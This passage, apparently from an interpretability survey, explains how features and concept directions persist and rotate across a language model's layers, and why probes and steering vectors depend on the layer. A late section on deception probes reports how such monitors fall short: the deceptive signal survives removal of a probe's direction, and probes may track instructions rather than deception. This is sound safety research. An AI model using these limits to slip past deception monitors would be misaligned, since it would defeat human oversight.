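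An invented three-dimensional example shows the calculation. The input dictionary contains $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, the MLP dictionary contains $(0, 1, 0)$, and the attention dictionary contains only $(0, 0, 1)$. A feature in the layer's output with direction $f = (0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0)$ has scores $s^{(R)} = 0.8$, $s^{(M)} = 0.6$ and $s^{(A)} = 0$. With a threshold of 0.5, it counts as an existing feature that the MLP changed, which fits because $f$ is 0.8 times the old direction plus 0.6 times the MLP's. Another feature, $g = (0,\ 0.96,\ 0.28)$, has scores $s^{(R)} = 0.28$, $s^{(M)} = 0.96$ and $s^{(A)} = 0.28$, so it counts as new. In practice the thresholds differ from layer to layer.

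A related method multiplies the decoder of one layer by the encoder of a later one. Laptev and colleagues credit it to Dunefsky and colleagues, who used it in 2024 to trace computations through MLPs. The product instead measures how strongly one feature pushes another on or off. If the encoder weights of $f$ are $(1,\ 0.5,\ {-0.4})$, the old feature $(1, 0, 0)$ raises the input to $f$ by 1 per unit of strength, while $(0, 0, 1)$ lowers it by 0.4. Decoder matching alone would miss this inhibition because the cosine between $f$ and $(0, 0, 1)$ is zero.

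Decoder matching has other limitations. It compares a feature with one candidate at a time, so if a layer assembles a feature from ten others in equal parts, the feature resembles none of them closely and is labeled unexplained. It also requires dictionaries that describe the same space. The published attention dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B describe activations with a different number of dimensions, so Laptev and colleagues had to train their own.

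### What persists and what is new in Gemma-2-2B

Laptev and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, using dictionaries of about 16,000 features. They took 5,000 tokens from web pages, children's stories, mathematical texts and Python code. For each active feature, they checked which of its matches in the input, attention and MLP dictionaries were active on the same token. Features with a high score for a dictionary tended to be active at the same time as their match there, so similar directions are a reasonable guide to shared activity.

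The origins of features change with depth. In the first six layers, many features had no active match. From the seventh to the sixteenth layer, the shares of each origin were fairly stable. In the last ten layers, more and more features came only from the previous layer. The share that came only from the MLP declined after the nineteenth layer, at about 73% of the depth. Later layers therefore seem to create fewer new features and mostly pass existing ones on. This is consistent with what Csordás and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 70B, where the second half of the model mainly refines the prediction, although the turning point in Gemma comes later.

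Few features appeared to come from attention. A published set of attention dictionaries for Llama shows a similar pattern, which suggests that the result is not due to a flaw in the newly trained ones. It is less clear why many features in the early layers were unmatched. They may be new combinations of several earlier features, or the dictionaries may describe these layers poorly.

To test whether the matches are causal, Laptev and colleagues removed a matched predecessor from the activation and checked whether the later feature switched off. Removing the best match switched it off much more often than removing a random one of the five best. Features with predecessors in both the residual stream and a module evidently draw on both, since removing one predecessor weakened them less than removing the only predecessor weakened other features.

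Linking matching features across many layers gives a flow graph, which traces a feature back towards the input. Laptev and colleagues used these graphs for steering. They chose ten features whose published descriptions fit the theme "scientific concepts and entities", nine of them in the last third of the model, and collected related features from earlier layers. They then suppressed these features while the model continued a sentence about the biggest problem of theoretical physics. Compared with suppressing only the ten original features, suppressing features in all layers up to a given one was better at keeping the text off the topic without making it incoherent, and the result depended less on the chosen strength. Their explanation is that several small changes distort the activations less than one large change.

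Promoting a topic gave less clear results. Changing features in many layers strengthened the topic but often made the text less coherent. The suppression experiment also changed more features than its baseline, so part of the gain may come from the extra changes rather than from following the features across layers.

A cruder way to follow features is to train a dictionary on one layer and apply it to all the others. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) did this in *The Birth of Knowledge*, using Pythia-12B and about 26,000 exam questions. Features from layers 10 and 15 were active mainly near their own layer, while those from layer 30 stayed active across a wider range of late layers. Features from layers 0 and 2 faded in the middle of the model and partly returned at the end, perhaps because the first and last layers both deal with specific tokens.

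The dictionaries had only 512 features, and only one could be active per question, so at best they capture broad subjects such as physics or law. The method also cannot distinguish a feature the model has dropped from one that has rotated to a direction the dictionary doesn't cover.

### Dictionaries that cover several layers

Instead of matching features afterwards, one can train a single dictionary on several layers at once. A crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, does this with one list of feature strengths $z$ for all layers. Every layer has its own encoder and decoder:

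$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_\ell W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell} h_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat h_\ell = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error over all layers plus a penalty on active features:

$$\sum_\ell \lVert h_\ell - \hat h_\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j \sum_\ell \lVert W_{\text{dec},j}^{\ell} \rVert$$

Here $W_{\text{dec},j}^{\ell}$ is the vector that gives the direction of feature $j$ at layer $\ell$. If this vector is close to zero in the first ten layers and long in the next ten, the feature appears at about layer 11. If its angle changes from layer to layer, the feature rotates. A crosscoder can therefore represent a rotating feature as one feature, whereas separate dictionaries would contain a separate copy for each layer. Barez and colleagues point out that removing such duplicates makes it much simpler to trace how a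 model computes something.

Crosscoders have two main variants. An acausal crosscoder reconstructs the same layers it reads (*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, 2026), so information from layer 20 can help reconstruct layer 5. An active feature therefore doesn't prove that layer 5 alone contained enough information to identify it. A causal crosscoder reconstructs each layer only from that layer and earlier ones, which matches the order in which the model computes.

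The main drawback of crosscoders is their size. *fmxcoders* (2026) tests a modified crosscoder with 16,384 features on eight middle layers of Gemma-2-2B. A standard crosscoder of that size has $2 \times 8 \times 2{,}304 \times 16{,}384$ weights, or about 604 million, compared with 75 million for an autoencoder on one layer. Covering all 26 layers would take nearly two billion weights, about the parameter count indicated by the "2B" in the model's name.

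Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* that crosscoders are also awkward for steering because $z$ combines all layers. One can still add a feature's direction at a single layer, but $z$ does not separately measure how active the feature already is at that layer.

Their alternative, RouteSAE, uses one ordinary autoencoder for many layers and a small router that chooses which layer to read. For each token, the router adds up the activations $h_\ell$ of the covered layers and computes a probability for each layer:

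$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_{\text{router}} \sum_\ell h_\ell\Big)$$

The autoencoder then receives only the activation from the most probable layer, multiplied by that layer's probability. The router adds very few parameters. Because each activation comes from one known layer, researchers can intervene at that layer.

Shi and colleagues trained RouteSAE on the middle half of the layers in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and compared it with autoencoders trained on a single layer about three quarters of the way through. With 64 features active per token, RouteSAE found 22.5% more interpretable features, and GPT-4o rated their interpretability 22.3% higher. Choosing layers at random sometimes yielded more features than RouteSAE did, though the number fell faster as the limit on active features rose. Part of the gain therefore comes from using several layers, regardless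 of how they are chosen.

In the same comparison, a crosscoder yielded only about 200 interpretable features, while RouteSAE yielded more than 4,000. This is weak evidence against crosscoders, because Shi and colleagues had to build their own crosscoder without published code, and they suspect that the activation threshold for counting a feature was too high for it.

RouteSAE gives each feature one direction for all layers, so a feature that rotates by a large angle will need several dictionary entries or be missed at some depths. It also reads only one layer per token, although a token can have one feature that is clearest early in the model and another that is clearest late.

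### The separation curve

Dictionaries start from whatever directions they find. If the concept is known in advance, one can instead measure how clearly the model distinguishes texts with the concept from texts without it at each layer. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, uses the distance between the means of the two classes, divided by the spread within them:

$$S(\ell) = \frac{\lVert \bar h_\ell^{\,\text{with}} - \bar h_\ell^{\,\text{without}} \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_\ell^{\text{with}} + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_\ell^{\text{without}}\big)}}$$

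The numerator is the length of the difference-of-means vector. In the denominator, $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ is the variance within one class, summed over all dimensions. Suppose that at layer 5 the means are 4 units apart and the denominator is 20, which gives $S = 0.2$. If at layer 15 the means are 30 apart and the denominator is 30, $S$ rises to 1. Without the division, the curve would rise partly because activations get longer in later layers.

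Two layers with the same $S$ may differ in linear readability, which is how well a linear probe can sort the classes. The denominator of $S$ counts spread in every dimension, and in language models a few dimensions often account for most of the variance. A linear probe can ignore dimensions that have nothing to do with the concept, but $S$ includes them.

Henry computed the curve for seven concepts (credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence) in 35 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, using 250 pairs of texts per concept and activations from the last token. Many curves had more than one peak, although the usual practice is to look for the one layer where separation is highest. In OPT-2.7B, for example, causation peaked at 3%, 12% and 72% of the depth.

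Henry divides each curve at the low points between peaks and calls each part a concept allocation zone. Each concept had an average of 2.2 zones per model. The zones always cover the whole network, so a concept with one peak gets one zone that includes every layer. The number of zones depends on how far a peak must stand out to be counted. In GPT-2 XL, the seven concepts had seven zones in total when the threshold was 10% of the curve's maximum, and ten when it was 0.5%.

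When a concept has an early and a late peak, its directions at the two peaks are related but far from identical. In 34 such cases, the average cosine between the two directions ranged from 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept, while random directions would give about 0.02. None of these cases concerned sentiment. Neither direction resembled the embeddings of typical words, so Henry found no support for the idea that the early direction reflects typical words and the late one meaning in context.

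This work calls for caution because it comes from a single independent researcher, and its second version, from August 2026, retracts several claims made in the first version three months earlier. The first version reported that concepts form in a similar order in different models, with a median rank correlation of 0.47. In the second, the correlation is 0.05, which is indistinguishable from chance, although it rises to 0.43 under another definition of a concept's main peak. None of the seven predictions Henry published in advance was confirmed.

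In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, the best place to intervene was after the zone where a concept forms, although the middle of the zone had been suggested. Removing the concept's direction worked about equally well at any layer after the concept had formed, and it did the least collateral damage in late layers. Most of these tests are partly circular, because they measured separation inside the model and the intervention removes the direction that defines separation. A pilot study of next-token predictions found no advantage of peak layers over comparable other layers.

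Another weakness is that one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote all the texts. For moral valence, the texts contrast good acts with bad ones instead of moral content with neutral content. The observation that there are several peaks is simpler than the failed predictions and doesn't depend on them, but others have yet to replicate it.

### How far directions turn

A companion paper, Henry's *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), measures how far a concept's direction rotates within each zone. It computes the difference-of-means direction at the zone's first and last layers and takes the absolute value of the cosine between them. Across 17 concepts in 29 models, the average was 0.285, or an angle of about 73 degrees. In 91.5% of the 493 concept-model pairs, the value was below 0.5, which means the direction had turned by more than 60 degrees.

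Some of this could be estimation error, because two vectors computed from different texts never match exactly. To check, Henry split the texts in half and computed the direction from each half at the same layer. Across seven models, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.97, so error alone would account for about 14 degrees. This check used the layers where separation is highest and the direction is easiest to estimate. The error is probably larger at the first layer of a zone, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

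The average also depends on how finely one divides the curve, since longer zones allow more rotation. The largest turn between two adjacent layers hardly depends on the division. Its cosine averaged 0.62, which corresponds to about 52 degrees.

Henry first recommended extracting a concept's direction just after a zone, where rotation has slowed, but the advantage of doing so came from intervening later rather than from waiting for the direction to settle. Removing that direction reduced separation at the model's output more than removing the one at the peak in 341 of 493 cases. Compared with removing directions from other layers of similar depth, it reduced separation more in only 263 cases, about as many as chance would predict.

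These large rotations seem to contradict the dictionary results, in which many features pass from layer to layer unchanged. The two can be compatible, because a difference-of-means vector is usually a mixture of several features. Suppose that at layer 8 favourable and unfavourable reviews differ only in a feature $\phi_1$, for cheerful words, and that by layer 16 the model has added a perpendicular feature $\phi_2$, for the reviewer's overall verdict:

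$$v_8 = 2\phi_1, \qquad v_{16} = 2\phi_1 + 3.46\,\phi_2$$

The length of $v_{16}$ is 4, so the cosine between the two vectors is $4 / (2 \times 4) = 0.5$. The sentiment direction has turned by 60 degrees, although $\phi_1$ has not changed. It is unknown how much of the measured rotation arises this way. Both lines of work include Gemma-2-2B, but the directions estimated from the two halves of the texts had a cosine of only 0.76, so 250 pairs are too few for a reliable direction in this model.

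### Using a vector at another layer

Whatever causes the rotation, a vector computed at one layer describes that layer. Let $u_8$ and $u_{16}$ be the sentiment directions at layers 8 and 16, each of length 1, with an angle of 60 degrees between them. If one adds $u_8$ at layer 16 with strength 4, the vector splits into a part along the current sentiment direction and a part along a perpendicular direction $n$:

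$$4u_8 = (4\cos 60^\circ)\,u_{16} + (4\sin 60^\circ)\,n = 2u_{16} + 3.46\,n$$

Only half of the vector's length lies along the direction that separates the classes at layer 16. Doubling the strength to 8 restores the intended 4 units along that direction, but it also doubles the perpendicular part to 6.93, which may change other things about the text. At the average cosine of 0.285, only 29% of the length would lie along the separating direction.

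Removing an outdated direction works even less well. If the stream contains $c$ units along $u_{16}$, subtracting its projection onto $u_8$ leaves $c\,(1 - \cos^2 60^\circ) = 0.75c$ along $u_{16}$. Because so much of the signal remains, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model does not need the concept. A probe that reads along $u_8$ would register only half of the signal at layer 16, so a threshold set at layer 8 would miss weaker cases.

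This calculation applies to vectors that researchers move to another layer. If they instead add $u_8$ at layer 8, where they computed it, layers 9 to 16 process it together with the rest of the stream. These layers may update it in the same way as the model's own sentiment signal, so its direction may change as the concept's direction does. Whether this happens depends on those layers and can't be determined from the angle between $u_8$ and $u_{16}$.

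A dictionary has the same limitation, so comparing layers fairly requires a new vector or dictionary for each layer, or a crosscoder that learns a separate direction for each layer.

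## Why classifiers often fail on early layers

Training a new probe at every layer solves the problem of outdated directions, but these probes still often do little better than chance in the first few layers, for four common reasons. Information from the relevant words may not yet have reached the token position the probe reads. The model may not have computed the concept yet. The activations may contain everything needed to compute the concept, but in a form a linear probe cannot use. Or the probe may have learned a surface cue that works on its training examples but fails on new text.

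### Missing words and missing facts

Attention in early layers draws mostly on nearby tokens, so a probe on the last token of a long film review may miss a verdict given in the first sentence, even if the activations at that sentence already reflect it.

In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) trained probes at each of the 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B to predict whether the two objects in a very short text, such as "A church and organ", are related. Bogdan then added about 100 words of identical filler after each text and read the activations at the last filler word. The probes still did considerably better than chance, but the best layers were deeper in the model. Filler placed before the text had almost no effect, so the shift came from the distance between the relevant words and the reading position rather than from the length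 of the text. When the relevant words are far from the reading position, a probe at those words can succeed at an earlier layer.

A probe can also fail because the model has not yet retrieved the relevant fact. For the statement "The city of Lodz is in the Dominican Republic", the activations at a position may not contain the fact that Lodz is in Poland, even when both names have reached that position. The fact is stored in the model's parameters, and some layer has to retrieve it. Until then, reading another position does not help, and a more powerful probe helps only if it learns geography from its own training examples. A reader who knows geography could work out from the two names that the statement is false, but this does not show that the model has retrieved the fact at that layer.

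### Exactly one of two

A linear probe sometimes fails even when the model has already retrieved all the information that the concept depends on. Let $a$ and $b$ be two features that are either 1 (true) or 0 (false), and let the concept be "exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true" (exclusive or, XOR). Suppose an early layer represents $a$ and $b$ along two perpendicular directions, and a later layer adds the value of the XOR along a third.

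| $a$ | $b$ | Exactly one true? | Early activation | Later activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | No | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |

If all four cases are equally common, the "yes" and "no" cases have the same mean early activation, (0.5, 0.5). The difference-of-means vector is therefore zero, even though $a$ and $b$ together determine the answer.

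Other linear probes cannot separate the classes either. A linear probe gives each case a score $s(a,b) = w_1 a + w_2 b + c$, and for any choice of weights

$$s(1,0) + s(0,1) = w_1 + w_2 + 2c = s(0,0) + s(1,1)$$

To separate the classes, both scores on the left would have to be above some threshold and both scores on the right below it, so the two sums could not be equal. A linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right, for example by answering "yes" whenever at least one feature is true. Ordinary logistic regression doesn't find even this solution, because when the four cases are equally common, its optimal weights are zero and it gives every case a probability of 0.5.

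One MLP can close the gap. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}$ leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ is active only if both features are true. The answer is then

$$x = a + b - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

After a layer writes $x$ along the third direction, the class means are (0.5, 0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0.5, 0). Their difference is (0, 0, 1), and a probe along this direction classifies every input correctly.

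A close natural equivalent is whether an animal would eat a certain food. Deer eat leaves but not meat, and lions eat meat but not leaves, so neither the animal nor the food alone predicts the answer. Bogdan gave Llama-3.2-3B texts such as "A leaf and a deer", trained probes only on herbivores and tested them on carnivores, or the reverse. A probe that had learned only that plants get eaten would fail this test. Accuracy peaked at layer 10, whereas probes for properties of single objects did best in layers 2 to 7.

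A nonlinear probe can help to diagnose such cases, because it can compute the combination itself. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares linear probes with probes that have one hidden layer. For one property, the linear probe reached only 0.560 in the second layer of a transformer, and the nonlinear probe did no better, at 0.525. This makes it less likely that the information was there in a nonlinear form, although a larger probe might have found it. (The gap between nonlinear probes and the logit lens has a separate use, in choosing a layer for steering.)

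### Cues that fail on new data

Early activations mostly represent individual tokens and their neighbours, so a classifier trained on them has to rely mainly on wording. It can classify many film reviews correctly from words such as "dreadful" and "wonderful", but it may label "I could happily have slept through this film" as favourable because of the word "happily". Testing on reviews from the same source will not reveal this weakness if individual words predict sentiment in those reviews too.

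A less obvious problem arises when some other feature never varies in the training data. Suppose we train a probe for $a$ on examples in which $b$ is always false. There, $a$ always has the same value as "exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true", so the two are indistinguishable in the training data, even though they have opposite values when $b$ is true.

This matters only if the model represents both $a$ and the combination. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a forum discussion, reports that models do so surprisingly often. In experiments on LLaMA-2-13B, linear probes could read such combinations even for pairs of features with no apparent connection, such as whether a text contains the word "true" and whether it contains "banana".

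The damage depends on how strongly the model represents the combination. Let $\phi_a$ and $\phi_x$ be perpendicular directions of length 1, and let the combination $x$ have strength $r$ relative to $a$. The difference of means in the training data is then $\phi_a + r\phi_x$, and a probe along it gives these scores:

| | $a$ false | $a$ true |
|---|---|---|
| Training data ($b$ false) | 0 | $1 + r^2$ |
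| New data ($b$ true) | $r^2$ | 1 |

If $r = 1$, both scores on the new data are 1, so the probe is useless. If $r = 0.5$, the scores are 0.25 and 1, on either side of the training midpoint of 0.625, so the probe still works but with a smaller margin. Participants in the discussion expect models to represent basic features more strongly than such combinations. This would explain why probes often transfer fairly well to new data.

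### Simple and complex tasks

How quickly readability rises depends on the task. Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, trained a linear probe at every layer of nine models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Gemma, LLaMA-2 and Qwen families. They used nine yes-or-no tasks, training on 80% of the examples and testing on the rest. The following results are AUROC values for Gemma-7B, which has 28 layers. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

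| Task | First layer | 25% | 50% | 67% | 83% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City is in the named country (Cities) | 0.44 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment of short film reviews (STSA) | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Sarcastic headlines (Sarcasm) | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
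| Hate speech in tweets (HateEval) | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Common-knowledge claims (CommonClaim) | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Factual statements (Counterfact) | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Questions with implicit steps (StrategyQA) | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Tracking coin flips (Coinflip) | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

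Sentiment, sarcasm and the city statements nearly reach their final level within the first quarter of the model and flatten out by about the middle. The last three tasks peak between half and two thirds of the depth and then decline. Accuracy follows the same pattern. For short film reviews, it rises from 67% in the first layer to 89% at a quarter of the depth and 94% at two thirds. For StrategyQA, it rises from 52% to 73% at two thirds, then falls to 60% in the last layer.

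Accuracy can be misleading when one class is much larger than the other. On CommonClaim, the first-layer probe has an accuracy of 74%, but its F1 score, which measures how well a classifier finds the positive class, is only 0.05. The probe evidently gave almost every claim the more common label, so its accuracy is not evidence of early understanding.

The first column shows another difference. Sentiment, sarcasm and hate speech are already partly readable, but probes for the city statements and Counterfact do no better than chance. The other models show a similar contrast. Jin and colleagues read the vector after the attention step in each layer, so even the first-layer probe had access to one round of attention. One round may be enough to collect some words from the review, and adding up favourable and unfavourable words is a reasonable way to guess sentiment. It is no use for the city statements.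 If a score is just a sum of one contribution from the city and one from the country, then

$$s(\text{Tokyo, Japan}) + s(\text{Lodz, Poland}) = s(\text{Tokyo, Poland}) + s(\text{Lodz, Japan})$$

and the true statements cannot all score higher than the false ones. This is the same obstacle as in the exactly-one-of-two example.

Coinflip extends that example to several features. A text describes who flips a coin and who does not, and the coin is still heads up only if the number of flips is even. As expected, the answer becomes readable late. The score of 0.71 in the first layer is surprising and may come from a surface cue in the texts, since LLaMA-7B reaches only 0.53 there. The dataset has just 500 examples, so differences of a few points between layers may be due to chance.

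Jin and colleagues conclude that models acquire more complex concepts in deeper layers. This is partly true by definition, because they classify a task as easy if probes succeed at an initial or middle depth. They also had three chat models answer the questions directly, which gives a more independent measure of difficulty. The resulting ranking matches the probe results only loosely. Sarcasm was the third-hardest task for the chat models (66% average accuracy), but its probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 at a quarter of the depth. Training on thousands of headlines may have let the probe pick up differences in style that the chat models did not use.

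### What counts as high-level

Bogdan's results on single objects seem to conflict with the idea that meaning takes shape in the middle layers. Bogdan used probes on two-word texts, such as "An apple", to predict properties that people had listed for the object, such as being edible. Across 300 objects and 20 properties, accuracy peaked in layers 2 to 7 of Llama-3.2-3B (7 to 25% of the depth), then declined and rose again in the last layers. Bogdan suggests that the model moves on to more abstract content in the middle layers and returns to less abstract content when it predicts the next word.

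Edibility is part of the meaning of "apple", but a lookup table could supply it from that word alone. The short delay before the peak may reflect detokenization. Edibility is not a high-level concept because it does not depend on several words in context, so its early peak is compatible with high-level concepts forming later. In the same model, relations between two objects peaked in layers 8 to 12, and analogies between two pairs of objects peaked in layers 10 to 15.

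How early a classifier can read a feature may depend on how many steps the model must carry out in sequence when simple addition is not enough. Dependence on several words does not explain all of Jin and colleagues' results, because sentiment and the truth of a city statement both depend on more than one word, but only sentiment is readable in the first layer. If the number of steps matters, this difference makes sense, since a rough judgment of sentiment needs few of them, while judging a city statement requires retrieving a fact and making a comparison. A StrategyQA question requires several facts.

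This fits both studies, but neither varied the number of steps while keeping everything else the same. There is also evidence against a simple rule. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, relations and analogies both peaked twice, in layers 12 to 16 and 25 to 33. Csordás and colleagues also found no tendency for questions with more factual steps to engage later layers.

### Token position and pooling

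Some researchers read one token, usually the last, while others average the activations over many tokens, which is known as pooling. For a linear probe, the score of an average is the average of the scores:

$$w^\top\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\Big) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w^\top h_t$$

Pooling the embeddings gives a classifier that adds up the effects of individual words and ignores their order, apart from any information about position. It can do fairly well on sentiment before the model has done any processing, whereas a probe on the final full stop would fail because that token's embedding contains no information about the other words. Pooling doesn't help a probe detect when exactly one of two conditions holds, because the probe still only adds.

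In later layers, pooling can do harm. Suppose that a concept shifts the score by $\mu$ at $k$ of the $T$ positions and that each position has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The ratio of signal to noise is $\mu/\sigma$ at one informative position. For the average it is

$$\frac{k\mu/T}{\sigma/\sqrt{T}} = \frac{k}{\sqrt{T}}\cdot\frac{\mu}{\sigma}$$

Pooling over $T$ tokens works better than reading a single token only if the number of tokens that carry the signal, $k$, is greater than $\sqrt{T}$. In a text of 100 tokens, that means more than ten. The threshold is probably higher in practice, because the noise at neighbouring positions is not independent. Once the last token holds a summary of the text, averaging it with many less informative tokens makes the concept harder to read. Pooling can therefore raise accuracy in early layers and lower it in late ones.

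Reading activations at the end of a long text can also make the last layers the best ones for a classifier. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics in Low-Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Saglam, Kassianik et al., 2025) tested how well a linear classifier could separate abstracts from pairs of scientific fields, such as physics and mathematics. The abstracts had up to 750 tokens, and the classifier used the activations just before the model would generate its first token. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fields were easiest to separate in layer 28, the last one, where 14 of 15 pairs were perfectly separable. This is the same model in which properties of single objects peaked in layers 2 to 7.

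The two studies differ in concepts and text lengths as well as in position. Saglam and colleagues also tested whether a boundary exists between two given sets of abstracts, rather than whether a classifier can predict the field of new ones. They excluded fields with fewer than 4,000 abstracts because a linear classifier can separate any two sets when there are fewer examples than dimensions. Bogdan's filler experiment is better evidence for the effect of position, since it changed little else.

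Probes can also use an activation's position as a cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes had a higher AUROC than the controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

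### What a probe's success leaves open

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced such controls out of concern that a strong probe may learn a task itself instead of revealing what the model has computed. Its main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. Representing these tags wouldn't help a language model predict text, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. The paper defines selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

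They tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent network that predates most transformers:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is hardly more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but it memorises the random tags far better. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Even the linear probe memorises a good deal.

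Selectivity and accuracy can rank layers differently. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises. High accuracy at an early layer may thus reflect access to the words more than a representation of the concept.

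Accuracy on a control task may depend on the model's representations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompt-based probe reached 74% accuracy on random tags, about 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had indicated the opposite. The paper suggests that the model's representations may help the probe learn the random tags. If only the probe mattered, it should learn them equally well from any representation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs many parameters or many examples gets a worse score, even if its final accuracy is high.

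A good control can still rule out simple explanations. *Refit the Probe* tests probes on parity, meaning whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. Control probes trained on labels from other sequences scored between 0.498 and 0.502 at every layer, while the real probes scored at least 0.9997. Memorisation or a positional cue could hardly produce such a gap.

Even a selective probe does not show that the model uses the concept. The readable combinations in LLaMA-2-13B are a likely example. One participant in the forum discussion suggests that they are a by-product of interference. If the same attention heads carry both $a$ and $b$, the model may represent $a$ slightly differently when $b$ is present. The activation then contains a small extra term:

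$$h = a\,\phi_a + b\,\phi_b + ab\,\varepsilon$$

"Exactly one of $a$ and $b$" equals $a + b - 2ab$, so a linear probe can recover it from these three terms if $\varepsilon$ points in its own direction. This works even if the model doesn't compute the combination for any purpose. A high probing score also doesn't identify the best layer for steering.

### Deception probes by layer

These problems matter for safety monitoring, where researchers hope to use probes to detect deceptive answers. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) measured probe accuracy by layer in six Qwen and DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models wrote arguments for correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions, and a linear probe used the last token's activations to classify each argument as deceptive or not. Combining the activations of several tokens lowered performance.

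Accuracy was close to 50% in early layers, peaked about two thirds of the way through the layers and declined slightly after that. The peak was below 70% in the smallest models, about 80% in Qwen's 7B and 14B models, and about 90% in the 7B DeepSeek model, which had extra training in reasoning. The low scores in early layers are understandable, because to recognise a deceptive argument, a model has to represent both which answer the text defends and which one is correct.

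Boxo and colleagues also removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe and repeated the process. Accuracy fell to chance after about 20 rounds in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in the two models with the most directions. Many directions therefore carry the information, and removing the one a single probe finds leaves most of it readable. However, the dataset is synthetic, and the researchers caution that arguing for a wrong answer on request may not be true deception.

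Accuracy on one dataset also does not guarantee that a probe will detect other kinds of deception. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues achieved good transfer, with AUROC values of 0.96 to 0.999 on new examples of strategic deception. But it also describes a case in which the training data did not determine what the probe measured. When the model is supposed to answer truthfully, the true answer is also the answer the task prescribes, so a probe trained only on such contexts could be measuring either one. For one prompt, two probes were both perfect on new examples of this kind, but when the true answer differed from the prescribed one, one probe scored 0.986 and the other 0.080.

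This problem arises when a feature never varies in the training data. The prescribed answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" if either the correct answer is "yes" or the task calls for a lie, but not both. If the training data contain no lies, the prescribed answer always matches the correct one.

The training examples can matter more than refinements to the probe. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the instructions used to create honest and deceptive examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. The best single probe for all types of deception improved AUROC by only 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type improved it by 0.108, but those probes were chosen with knowledge of the results, so 0.108 is an upper limit. They recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception they want to detect and train probes for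 those. Choosing a layer requires the same care, because if performance across layers is measured on only one kind of deception, researchers cannot tell whether the probe at the best layer detects deception in general or only the instruction to deceive.

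## Which layers can be steered

Finding the layers at which a concept can be steered requires an intervention, because a probe only shows where the concept can be read. The usual test is a layer sweep, in which researchers add a vector at one layer, score the text the model generates, and repeat this at every other layer. Layers near the middle often score highest, hence the rule of thumb that middle layers work best for steering. But the best layer also depends on the concept, the model, the vector and the token positions where researchers add it.

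### How a layer sweep works

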